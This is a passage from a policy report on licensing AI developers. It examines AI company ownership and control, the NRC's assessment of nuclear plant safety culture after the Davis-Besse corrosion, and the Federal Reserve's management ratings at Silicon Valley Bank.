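Anthropic separates ownership from control more sharply. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a list of people with a 5% "interest" might leave the trust out, depending on how DIGIT defines the word. The 1978 Act would cover the trust, because its test applies to any class of voting shares and the trust holds a whole class. An authority should also ask which shareholders could combine to weaken the trust, since Anthropic has said a large enough majority of them can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

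Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, so it would come first on any ownership list. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, though they own a much smaller part of its equity. New York's 50% rule would probably not cover either founder unless DIGIT counted votes and treated them as a group. A bank regulator would look beyond Alphabet and ask about each founder's voting power.

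SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so xAI's founder, Elon Musk, now controls it through another company. Before the merger he had roughly 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. Any bank test would identify him as a controller. If SpaceX filed in New York as a public company, his place on its list could again depend on whether DIGIT counted votes or equity. A new authority vetting him would have to decide whether it could really tell a founder to give up control of a company that might not function without him.

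Cloud companies are harder to classify because they supply computing power as well as money. As part of the deal that gave Microsoft its stake, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Purchases on that scale would very probably trigger the Federal Reserve's presumption of control even if the investor held only 5% of the voting shares. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023 also helped to reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman as chief executive, though Microsoft could reply that it does not choose OpenAI's directors.

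Anthropic buys computing power from Google and Amazon, two of its major investors. Court documents made public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. The Federal Reserve's sliding scale would not treat such a stake as control, however much Anthropic depended on Google's chips, because the scale starts from an investor's share of the votes. An AI authority should assess that dependence separately.

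An AI authority would gain little by investigating whether Microsoft or Google is honest enough to own shares in a developer. Bank regulators have often asked minority investors for passivity commitments, which are promises not to use their stakes to influence management. An AI authority could similarly ask a cloud investor to promise not to use its supply contract to influence a release or the choice of directors, and to give several months' notice before cutting off computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, the 2020 rule made individually negotiated commitments less necessary in banking, but an AI authority would oversee few enough developers to negotiate each one.

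## Assessing safety culture: what nuclear regulators do

An authority that has vetted a developer's owners, directors and executives still knows little about how everyone else behaves when a safety problem threatens a deadline. That depends on what nuclear regulators call safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine whether an organisation puts safety ahead of competing goals. The term came into use after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, developed its current method of assessing safety culture in 2006, largely because it had missed problems at a plant in Ohio.

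### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant, on Lake Erie, cools its reactor with pressurised water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. A steel lid more than six inches thick closes the reactor vessel, and the control rods pass through the lid inside metal tubes called nozzles. During the 1990s some nozzles cracked and water began to seep onto the lid. As the water evaporated, it left concentrated acid, which slowly corroded the steel.

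Staff saw many signs of this. They found boric acid on the lid during successive refuelling shutdowns, but blamed joints higher up that had leaked before. By 2000 the deposits were the colour of rust, although boric acid is white. Workers could not clean all the deposits off, and the plant restarted with acid still on the lid. Air coolers elsewhere in the building kept clogging with acid, so workers kept cleaning them. Filters in the radiation monitors filled with fine rust, and workers simply changed them more often. Managers had also repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings in the structure above the lid, which would have let people see and clean its top.

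In early 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles, which could make a nozzle break off. That August the NRC pressed the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, at the end of March 2002, because closing early would be expensive. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but accepted a compromise date of February 16 after FirstEnergy reassured them with misleading accounts of its earlier inspections. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

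In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Only the stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back the cooling water.

NRC inspectors were at the plant every working day and knew about the clogged coolers and filters, but they did not connect these problems with the lid, and the agency rated Davis-Besse among the plants that needed no extra attention. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had decided to wait largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this. The inspector general also found that staff had in effect demanded proof of danger before acting, although the law allowed them to act if they lacked reasonable assurance of safety. An AI authority could easily make the same mistake, because a developer will usually know more than officials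 about whether a worrying sign is harmless.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) says that severe problems arose at Davis-Besse and at the Millstone plant in Connecticut because managers ignored or punished workers who raised concerns. The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed for two years. When it allowed a restart in March 2004, it ordered annual independent assessments of the plant's safety culture for five years.

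### How the NRC judges culture

In 2004, the NRC's commissioners decided against writing a regulation on safety culture or making it part of every plant's routine inspection, according to an internal NRC study, *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023). They also told staff to rely on what inspectors observed rather than survey plant workers. The resulting system has three parts: a statement of what a good culture looks like, a way of recording the causes of everyday failures, and a full assessment for plants that perform badly.

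The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) lists nine traits of a positive culture:

- leaders show a commitment to safety in their decisions;
- the organisation finds and fixes problems promptly;
- everyone takes personal responsibility for safety;
- staff plan and control their work so that it stays safe;
- the organisation keeps learning;
- people can raise concerns without fear of retaliation;
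- communication keeps its focus on safety;
- people trust and respect one another;
- staff avoid complacency and keep questioning existing conditions.

These traits matter most when safety conflicts with production, schedules or cost. In the statement, the NRC warns, for example, that some bonus schemes could work against a safe decision. But it also says that it did not write the traits for use in inspections and will not track an organisation's values, which it leaves to the organisation. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer and critic of the agency, mocked this approach in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014), writing that the NRC had declared good safety cultures to be "swell" without requiring anyone to have one.

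Inspectors deal with culture more indirectly. If they find that a maintenance worker did a job without an approved work order, they record the failure and may tag it with its main cause, such as poor control of work. The tags fall into three groups: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and freedom to raise concerns. If enough findings at one plant share a cause, the NRC tells the operator that it sees a "cross-cutting theme". If the theme persists, the NRC can declare a "cross-cutting issue".

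More serious failures trigger the full assessment. The NRC grades each finding green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing risk, and uses the grades to place each plant in one of five columns. Under the assessment manual that the NRC (2026) revised in May, one yellow finding puts a plant in the third column. The operator should work out whether its culture contributed to the finding. If inspectors find a cultural cause that the operator missed, they may request an independent assessment. Several yellow findings or a single red one puts the plant in the fourth column, where the NRC expects the operator to hire a third party to assess its culture. NRC staff also assess the culture, unless they have checked the third party's work closely enough to rely on it. The NRC orders plants in the fifth column to shut down.

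Under the NRC's guide to these assessments, officials should examine each trait with at least two methods and two people working independently. They interview staff chosen at random, watch people work, read documents and reconstruct past events. They might count how often supervisors mention deadlines in meetings and how often they mention safety. They read a year of minutes from senior managers' meetings, a sample of anonymized performance reviews, and the terms of managers' bonuses. Low morale does not count against a plant unless it weakens safety. The most worrying findings are that senior managers behave inconsistently with the traits, that one critical department has several weaknesses, or that weaknesses are spread across most departments. The assessors describe these weaknesses without grading the culture, whereas US bank examiners give a bank's management a score.

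Very little of this binds the operator directly. The policy statement is unenforceable, and a tag is not a violation, although the failure that led to it may be. The manual's instructions are for NRC staff, so an operator is legally required to commission a culture assessment only if the NRC orders one. McKenna's team found that only one part of safety culture was covered by a regulation, which bars employers from punishing workers for raising safety concerns.

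### Whether the tags give early warning

McKenna's team looked at records from 2007 to 2021 to see whether tags preceded a decline in a plant's performance. Among plants in the best column, 42% of those with at least 14 human-performance tags in a year moved to a worse column the next year, compared with 18% of those with fewer. For tags about finding and fixing problems, the figures were 43% of plants with at least six tags and 17% of the rest.

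So the tags carried some information, although more than half of the heavily tagged plants did not get worse. The tags also measure culture less directly than their name suggests. Inspectors can assign one only after finding a failure, and they tagged about 80% of minor findings each year. A high number of tags therefore mostly reflects a high number of failures, and it would not be surprising if a plant with many failures had more the following year.

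The NRC had more difficulty acting on the warnings. In 2008 two plants with known cross-cutting issues entered the third column. Inspectors accepted the operators' own analyses instead of assessing the plants' safety cultures themselves. Both plants were back in the third column in 2010, and by 2011 one had fallen to the fourth and the other was under special oversight for plants in a prolonged shutdown. Five plants have had the full assessment since 2006, and it found weaknesses in several traits at each. McKenna's team concluded that in every case the system's failure to prompt early action had contributed to the decline.

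The team considered the full assessment highly effective because none of the five plants had since returned to the third or fourth column. This is weak evidence, because Fort Calhoun closed in 2016 and Pilgrim in 2019, so neither had long to relapse, and all five plants also went through intensive inspection and repairs.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Until this year, inspectors chose from 23 causes when recording why a failure happened. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, Gavrilas (2025), the NRC's senior staff official, proposed using only the three broad groups. Gavrilas argued that many failures had several causes and that inspectors and operators were wasting time deciding which one to record. Some people outside the agency wanted to abolish the tags, and some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high to be useful. The NRC had declared only two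 cross-cutting issues since 2015. Gavrilas wanted to keep the system because nothing else in routine oversight tracked culture, and because of the associations McKenna's team had found.

The commissioners agreed on January 26, 2026, and also asked staff to reconsider the thresholds for a cross-cutting theme (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The changes took effect on May 14 (NRC, 2026). An accumulation of white findings no longer moves a plant into the third column, and white findings that operators identify themselves no longer affect a plant's column. The second change gives operators less reason to avoid looking for faults, but both changes keep more plants out of the column in which the NRC can request a culture assessment. To compensate, the NRC has given inspectors new guidance on following up cultural concerns at plants in the second column.

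Inspectors will also spend less time at plants. In March the commissioners approved a reorganisation of routine inspections that NRC staff estimated would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The NRC justified it by pointing to better performance across the industry since 2000. The latest results are good, with 90 reactors in the best column in 2025, five in the second and none in the others, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. However, fewer inspections will probably produce fewer findings and fewer tags, whether or not cultures are improving.

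### What a survey of plant workers found

The commissioners had ruled out surveys as an inspection tool, but the industry ran its own survey in 2010. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared the results with each plant's record. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that owned the data.

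The institute invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant to take part and received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of those in the United States. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. Morrow and colleagues reduced 110 questions to 60, which they grouped into nine factors, including management's commitment to safety, training quality and a questioning attitude. They averaged the answers at each site and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

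A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Here a negative correlation means that plants with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems.

| Measure of performance | Correlation with overall score, 2010 | Correlation with overall score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
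| Findings tagged with a cultural cause | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| NRC oversight column | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.*

The strongest of these, −0.45, corresponds to about 20% of the variation. Questioning attitude had the most consistent link with allegations, at −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. About 11 of the full set of 220 correlations would look significant by chance if culture and performance were unrelated, but far more than 11 did.

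The 2010 figures cannot show whether poor survey scores preceded poor performance. The survey ran from June to August, after some of that year's shutdowns, and an emergency shutdown might well lower staff's opinion of management. Old equipment or a tight budget could also cause both poor scores and poor performance. The 2011 figures help establish the order of events, but a plant that was badly run in 2010 would probably have been badly run in 2011 whatever its staff had said. To test whether better culture improves performance, researchers would need to repeat the survey over several years and see whether scores changed before performance did. Morrow and colleagues also stress that nobody has established a score that separates healthy cultures from unhealthy ones.

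Other evidence is mixed. An earlier research review for the NRC found that evidence linking culture to safety was stronger for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. The Brookhaven National Laboratory paper *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reported that a scale designed to measure safety culture failed to distinguish between groups in one plant that should have differed.

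A licensing authority should be especially careful with surveys, because workers might answer more favourably if their employer's licence depended on the results, which it did not in this survey. Questions about what managers and colleagues do were more informative than statements about workers' own responsibility for safety. Nearly everyone agreed with those statements, which averaged 6.54 out of 7, and the answers had little connection with performance.

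### Three judgments on an operator's fitness

Beyond assessing safety culture, the NRC can consider a licence applicant's character under the US Atomic Energy Act. Two disputes in the 1980s tested what that meant.

The first case followed the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when the core of Unit 2 partly melted. Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut for refuelling. The NRC ordered it to stay shut until it had held hearings on, among other things, whether the company's managers were competent to run it. As the first round of hearings ended in 1981, officials discovered that operators had cheated in their licensing examinations, and the hearings reopened. Investigators also established that staff at Unit 2 had falsified leak tests before the accident. The operating company pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over those tests in 1984 and did not contest six others. The commissioners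 nevertheless voted 4–1 in May 1985 to allow a restart. By then the parent company had moved its reactors into a new subsidiary and replaced many of the managers. Unit 1 restarted in October, after being shut down for more than six years.

The second dispute concerned the South Texas Project, which Houston Lighting & Power was building. In 1980 the NRC fined the company $100,000 after finding that its contractor's staff had harassed and threatened the inspectors checking construction quality. The commissioners stated that either "abdication of responsibility" or "abdication of knowledge" could justify refusing a licence on grounds of character or competence, so the company could not defend itself by saying it had not known. A licensing board then examined the company's honesty, its past failures and what it had done about them. In 1984 the board found in its favour, after the company had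 replaced the contractor, and the first reactor received its full licence in 1988. The commissioners' principle would be useful for AI, because developers also hand important work to contractors.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has considered whether the company responsible for the Fukushima disaster should run another nuclear plant. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) applied in 2013 to restart two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. The regulator checked the design and, in 2017, also questioned TEPCO's leaders about their attitude to safety. It found the company eligible on condition that TEPCO wrote its promises, such as not putting profit before safety, into the plant's legally binding safety rules.

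The regulator approved those rules in autumn 2020. That September an employee had entered the plant's central control room using a colleague's identity card. The regulator's own staff heard about it the next day but did not tell the commissioners until January 2021. Inspectors then learned that intrusion detectors had been out of order for long periods without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 the regulator barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. It lifted the ban in December 2023, after a long inspection and a second review that again found TEPCO eligible. The governor of Niigata, the local prefecture, consented to a restart in November 2025. TEPCO started Unit 6 in January 2026, stopped it within about a day after a control-rod alarm, and started it again in February.

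All three operators eventually got permission. Each inquiry began after an accident or serious misconduct, so these cases are weak evidence on whether officials can recognise an unfit operator in advance. They are better evidence that judging fitness gives a regulator leverage, since the companies replaced managers, dropped a contractor or accepted binding promises to satisfy their regulators. But the regulators could wait because a closed reactor keeps most of its value. An AI model loses much of its value within a year or two, so taking six years to decide on a licence would in effect mean refusing it.

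### Evidence from an AI developer

An AI authority could apply the NRC's method to records that a developer already has or could easily keep. Four of the nine traits suit this especially well.

| Trait | Evidence to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to raise concerns | A log of staff concerns showing who closed each one, when and why; the terms offered to departing staff | Managers close complaints about their own decisions |
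| Finding and fixing problems | A list of known safety faults and near misses, with original and revised deadlines | Staff mark a fault as fixed and it returns |
| Leaders' decisions | Planned and actual dates of recent launches, with the reason for each delay; bonus criteria | Launches slip for product faults but never for safety |
| Questioning attitude | Notes from meetings that dismissed an odd result, and any checks made afterwards | Staff accept the first harmless explanation without testing it |

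None of these records would be conclusive. A developer that never delays a launch for safety may have allowed enough time for testing. Officials could therefore review every request for more time that safety staff made in the past two years and count how many managers granted. If staff made six requests across the last ten launches and managers refused them all, officials would have good reason to read those decisions closely.

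The number of concerns is equally ambiguous. Many reports inside a company can mean that employees trust its system, but Morrow and colleagues thought that employees were more likely to go to the NRC when they had lost confidence in their plant's own process. An authority should therefore count internal reports and reports to the regulator separately. It could then follow the NRC's rule of using two methods by also interviewing some of the people whose concerns the company had closed and a random sample of staff who had never raised any.

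California's SB 53 has made some of this evidence easier to obtain. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law does not give officials a routine right to read the reports, but a licence could add one.

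There is little research on culture inside frontier developers, and apparently nothing comparable to the nuclear survey. The closest may be a 2023 study by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, who interviewed 25 technology workers about AI ethics in their companies. Those workers struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, found it hard to express their goals in the metrics that companies reward, and lost useful contacts whenever teams reorganised. People who raised problems often took some personal risk. The study covered technology companies generally, and people who agree to discuss such problems may have had worse experiences than their colleagues.

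Most other evidence comes from disputes at OpenAI. Until May 2024 the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on long-term safety, resigned the same month and wrote that safety culture had taken second place to products. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, called for anonymous reporting channels and an end to agreements that bar criticism. The agreements are the strongest evidence because anyone can read their terms. The resignation and the June appeal show that some well-placed people were unhappy, but not how many of their colleagues agreed.

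### What does not carry over

The NRC can compare about 95 reactors and has more than 25 years of records under its present system. An AI authority would have perhaps ten companies. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must reach about 0.25 with 63 plants but about 0.63 with ten companies, which is higher than any correlation between culture and performance that Morrow and colleagues found. The authority could not expect to learn from statistics which warning signs matter. It would have to rely on close study of individual cases, and would find it harder to defend its conclusions if a developer challenged them.

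Reactor designs also change slowly, so inspectors usually know what correct work looks like. They can check, for example, whether a worker had an approved work order. AI developers have few such settled procedures, and a good way of testing one model may be inadequate for the next, so inspectors would at first have to hold each developer to its own rules. They could still ask questions that do not depend on the technology, such as whether a manager punished someone for raising a concern.

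The NRC's columns also depend on measured performance, so a plant normally has to fail visibly before anyone assesses its culture in full. To avoid waiting for a failure or relying on evaluation results, an authority would need to assess every AI developer on a schedule. McKenna's team considered this for nuclear plants and estimated that each visit would take 60 to 80 inspector hours, with visits every two or three years. Even if assessing an AI developer took ten times as long, ten companies would need at most 8,000 hours per cycle, roughly the annual work of four or five people. Finding assessors who understand both AI research and how organisations behave would be harder.

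Each American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, who can walk into the control room and talk to workers without an appointment. No AI developer has government inspectors with comparable access, and the outside assessors that some developers have admitted work under terms the company has agreed to. An inspector at an AI company would learn more from launch approvals, incident reports and internal discussions than from walking around the offices, although employees who knew that an official was reading might move their frank conversations elsewhere. Access was not enough at Davis-Besse, where the inspectors knew about the rust in the filters but did not press FirstEnergy to explain where it was coming from.

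## Rating management over time: bank examiners and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Unlike the NRC's culture assessors, American bank examiners grade a bank's board and executives, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a poor score restricts what the bank can do. The scores are normally secret, but after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published the ones its examiners had given the bank, with extracts from their letters. Outsiders can therefore see how examiners used the management rating as the bank got into serious trouble.

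### The CAMELS system

The CAMELS rating system is named for its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Asset quality is mostly about whether borrowers will repay. Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back, and sensitivity to market risk is how much the bank would lose if, say, interest rates rose. Regulators adopted the system in 1979, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), and examiners score each component from 1, the best, to 5.

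Examiners also give the bank a composite score on the same scale. They weigh the components by judgment rather than averaging them, and under the version of the rating system in use since 1997, they give management special consideration. A composite of 3 means they have some concerns but think the bank is unlikely to fail.

To rate management, examiners consider how well the board oversees the executives, whether the bank plans for new risks, and whether its internal controls and audits work. They also look at pay, succession, whether one person dominates the bank, and how readily it has fixed the faults that earlier examiners found. The bank's overall performance counts too, so good profits can raise a rating that is meant to judge the people in charge.

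A bank needs a rating of 2 or better for both management and the composite to count legally as "well managed". Without that status, its parent company generally cannot buy other financial companies or enter new lines of financial business, and the parent must sign an agreement to correct the problems. A worse rating also raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and makes regulators less likely to approve a merger. It does not by itself require the bank to raise capital or sell risky assets.

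Examiners report individual faults separately. The Federal Reserve calls a fault a "matter requiring attention" if the bank has a reasonable time to fix it, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. If the bank is slow, regulators can negotiate an informal agreement called a memorandum of understanding, or issue a formal order.

### What supervisors saw and did at SVB

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that funded them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Most of the growth came from deposits. More than 94% of deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

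The bank put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds. These carry almost no risk of default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. If a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that yields 1.5% a year, and new bonds then start to yield 4%, the old bond will sell for only about $80. Accounting rules let a bank leave such a loss out of its capital if it intends to hold the bond until it matures, when it will get the full $100 back. SVB could hold its bonds that long only if its depositors kept their money in the bank.

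The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review describes how supervision lagged behind this growth. Scheduled examination hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. In 2021 the bank moved into a programme with stricter standards for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The threshold had been $50 billion until 2018, and raising it delayed the move by at least three years. The bank's supervisory team was to grow from about eight people to 20, but it was not fully staffed until August 2022.

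The table sets out the main findings and what followed from each.

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Deposits concentrated among venture capital and private equity firms, with no formal plan for the risk | Issued a finding on liquidity; rated management 2 and liquidity 1 |
| April 2020 | A risk department without enough authority, tools or resources | Rated management 2 and liquidity 1 |
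| February 2021 | Less than satisfactory technology management | Issued three urgent findings; later dropped a planned memorandum |
| May 2021 | Growth outpacing risk management | Issued two findings; rated management 2 and liquidity 1 |
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plans | Issued six findings; postponed new ratings by six months |
| May 2022 | Ineffective board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings; gave the bank 90 days to respond |
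| August 2022 | The same governance failings, but supposedly sufficient liquidity | Lowered management and the composite to 3 and liquidity to 2 |
| September 2022 | Ratings too low for "well managed" status | Restricted acquisitions and new activities; required an agreement to fix the deficiencies |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued a finding; planned a downgrade but did not deliver it |

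By early 2022 both the supervisors and the bank had concluded that the bank's chief risk officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. The officer left in April, and the bank did not fill the post until December. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the department. Federal rules required the bank to have a chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, explains that supervisors could have cited a violation but chose not to because the bank was looking for a suitable candidate. That year one of the bank's directors told supervisors that controls always lag growth.

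Executives also changed how the bank measured its risks. One standard measure is the economic value of equity, the present value of a bank's assets minus that of its liabilities. When rates rise, long-term bonds lose much of their value, while deposits that customers can withdraw at any time hardly change in value, so the difference shrinks. SVB had exceeded its own limit on this measure on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it began to assume that its deposits would stay longer. Under this assumption, the liabilities fell further in value when rates rose, which offset more of the loss on the bonds. The reported risk fell, although the bank had not sold any bonds to reduce it.

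In October the bank made a similar change to its liquidity stress test. The new assumptions cut the cash it appeared to need over 30 days by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about this change and planned to examine it in 2023. During 2022 the bank also removed its hedges, contracts that would have protected it against rising rates, because it expected rates to fall. Executives' bonuses depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

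Unrecorded losses on the bonds SVB intended to hold to maturity grew from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later. The bank's capital was $15.5 billion. On March 8, 2023, its parent announced that the bank had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and that it needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank.

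Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had made it write plans, answer letters and stop acquiring financial companies. As far as either review shows, they never ordered it to raise capital, restore its hedges or hold more cash. They had spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding on the governance problems. The draft that the Federal Reserve's review cites is dated March 10, the day the bank failed.

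### Too slow, or looking at the wrong thing?

The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, mainly criticised delay. According to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*, the review found that supervisors misjudged the bank's problems and then took too long to act on them. The record contains plenty of evidence for this. In early 2021 examiners told SVB they were preparing an enforcement action over its technology, then dropped the action. That autumn the new team considered lowering the bank's ratings, but their colleagues had called it satisfactory only months earlier, and officials wanted more evidence before reversing that judgement. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of evidence, although no written policy required it.

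Other critics think examiners focused too much on process. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee in May 2023 compared their work to management consulting and called for closer attention to the core risks to a bank's finances. The inspector general's report has the best evidence for this view. In June 2022, the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff warned about banks with large unrecorded bond losses and put SVB's parent on a watch list. The examination team proposed a full review of the bank's interest-rate risk, but prioritized governance, risk management and internal audit, and eventually scheduled the review for May 2023. In their August 2022 letter, examiners even described the bank's holdings of cash and government-backed bonds as reducing its risk.

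These accounts largely describe different years. Until 2021, examiners let good financial results excuse weak management. The Federal Reserve OIG found that examiners cited the bank's sound finances as evidence that the board was doing its job in the examination that began in 2018. The large-bank team that took over in 2021 instead concentrated on management while the finances deteriorated.

The tool that helped plan the earlier examinations made matters worse. For 2019, it recommended 3,920 hours on SVB's lending and 50 on its liquidity. Regulators had designed it for small community banks and tested it against the 2008 crisis. Examiners spent more time on SVB than the tool recommended, but some believed they had to stay close to its figures.

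The two official reports also disagree about the earlier period. The Federal Reserve's review found no sign that examiners had discussed lowering the management score, but the inspector general found that they had considered it in early 2021. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the reports also differ on causes. Barr's review partly blames looser rules and a less assertive culture under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. The inspector general does not blame the culture, and blames the looser rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The inspector general is probably more reliable on this point, because Barr was judging his predecessor's policies.

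The critics of process have the better case about what might have saved the bank. SVB could have answered all three of the May 2022 governance findings on time and still owned the same bonds. But the critics make acting on numbers sound too easy. At the end of August 2022, the bank's own stress test showed it was about $18 billion short of the cash it would need to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and a binding rule required it to hold enough. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of this as an "operational" shortfall. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the review, officials still thought in January 2023 that the liquidity rating might go up or down.

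The management findings and the missed losses were connected. In May 2022, supervisors told SVB that its risk management did not work and that its auditors did not challenge executives enough, but they kept relying on the same executives' figures. They would have used the poor management rating better by treating it as a reason to recalculate the bank's interest-rate and liquidity risks themselves.

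### How reliable the ratings are

A single failure cannot show whether examiners' ratings are usually informative. Lewis Gaul and Jonathan Jones, economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found in *CAMELS Ratings and Their Information Content* (2021) that the ratings helped to predict a bank's later condition even after allowing for public financial data. Examiners therefore seem to learn something on site that those data leave out.

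Examiners' knowledge of a bank goes out of date. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther (1998) compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model that used only a bank's published accounts. If more than two quarters had passed since the examination, the model was usually better at identifying the banks that would fail. Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez (1999), however, found that old ratings still added useful information to current accounts for one and a half to three years. Both results can be true, because an old rating may be a poor forecast by itself and still improve a forecast based on current accounts.

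The management score's separate contribution is harder to establish. Examiners know the bank's financial results when they set the score, and then give it extra weight in the composite, so the results and both scores tend to move together. At SVB, the management and composite scores matched in all four sets of ratings issued between 2019 and 2022. Both were downgraded from 2 to 3 on the same day, while capital, asset quality and earnings stayed at 2. A close correlation between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that management drives a bank's condition, because examiners' instructions help to produce that correlation. A better test would compare banks with similar accounts and similar scores on the other components to see whether those with worse management scores got into trouble more often.

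*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, measured disagreement between federal and state bank examiners. The two take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank's condition does not determine who examines it. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly undid this by raising ratings more often when their turn came. The differences were related to how much weight each side gave the local economy and, to some extent, to each side's resources. The study found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

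Banks also reported worse loans and more capital when federal examiners were in charge. Management scores are supposed to supplement a bank's accounts, but the accounts therefore also depend partly on who is inspecting them. Greater leniency by state regulators was associated with more bank failures, which suggests that the tougher examiners' strictness was at least partly warranted. The study measures a consistent gap between agencies, and two examiners from the same agency might differ by more or less. SVB did not benefit from alternating examiners, because federal and state officials carried out its main examinations together and agreed on the scores.

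### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, American regulators have been changing supervision in the way the critics of process wanted. The Federal Reserve began with its separate ratings for large banks' parent companies, which cover capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Before November 2025, a company lost its "well managed" status if it was deficient in any one of these areas. It can now keep the status with one deficiency, unless it is in the most serious category.

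Under the new definition, SVB's parent would have counted as well managed in August 2022, seven months before it collapsed. Examiners that month judged its governance deficient, in the less serious category, but passed its capital and liquidity. The bank's own score of 3 for management would still have triggered restrictions. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reported in June that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now counted as well managed, up sharply from 2024. An easier definition would raise that figure even if no bank had improved.

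On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalised a joint rule on when they can act against a bank. An "unsafe or unsound practice" must now depart from generally accepted standards of prudence and must have caused, or be likely to cause, material financial harm to the bank or the deposit insurance fund, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs*, by the law firm Cooley, notes that no regulation had defined the term before and that the rule also makes it harder to issue a matter requiring attention. Examiners must put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation, according to the OCC (2026). The rule took effect on November 2. The Federal Reserve did not join it but has adopted similar standards through guidance (Crowell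 & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*, 2026).

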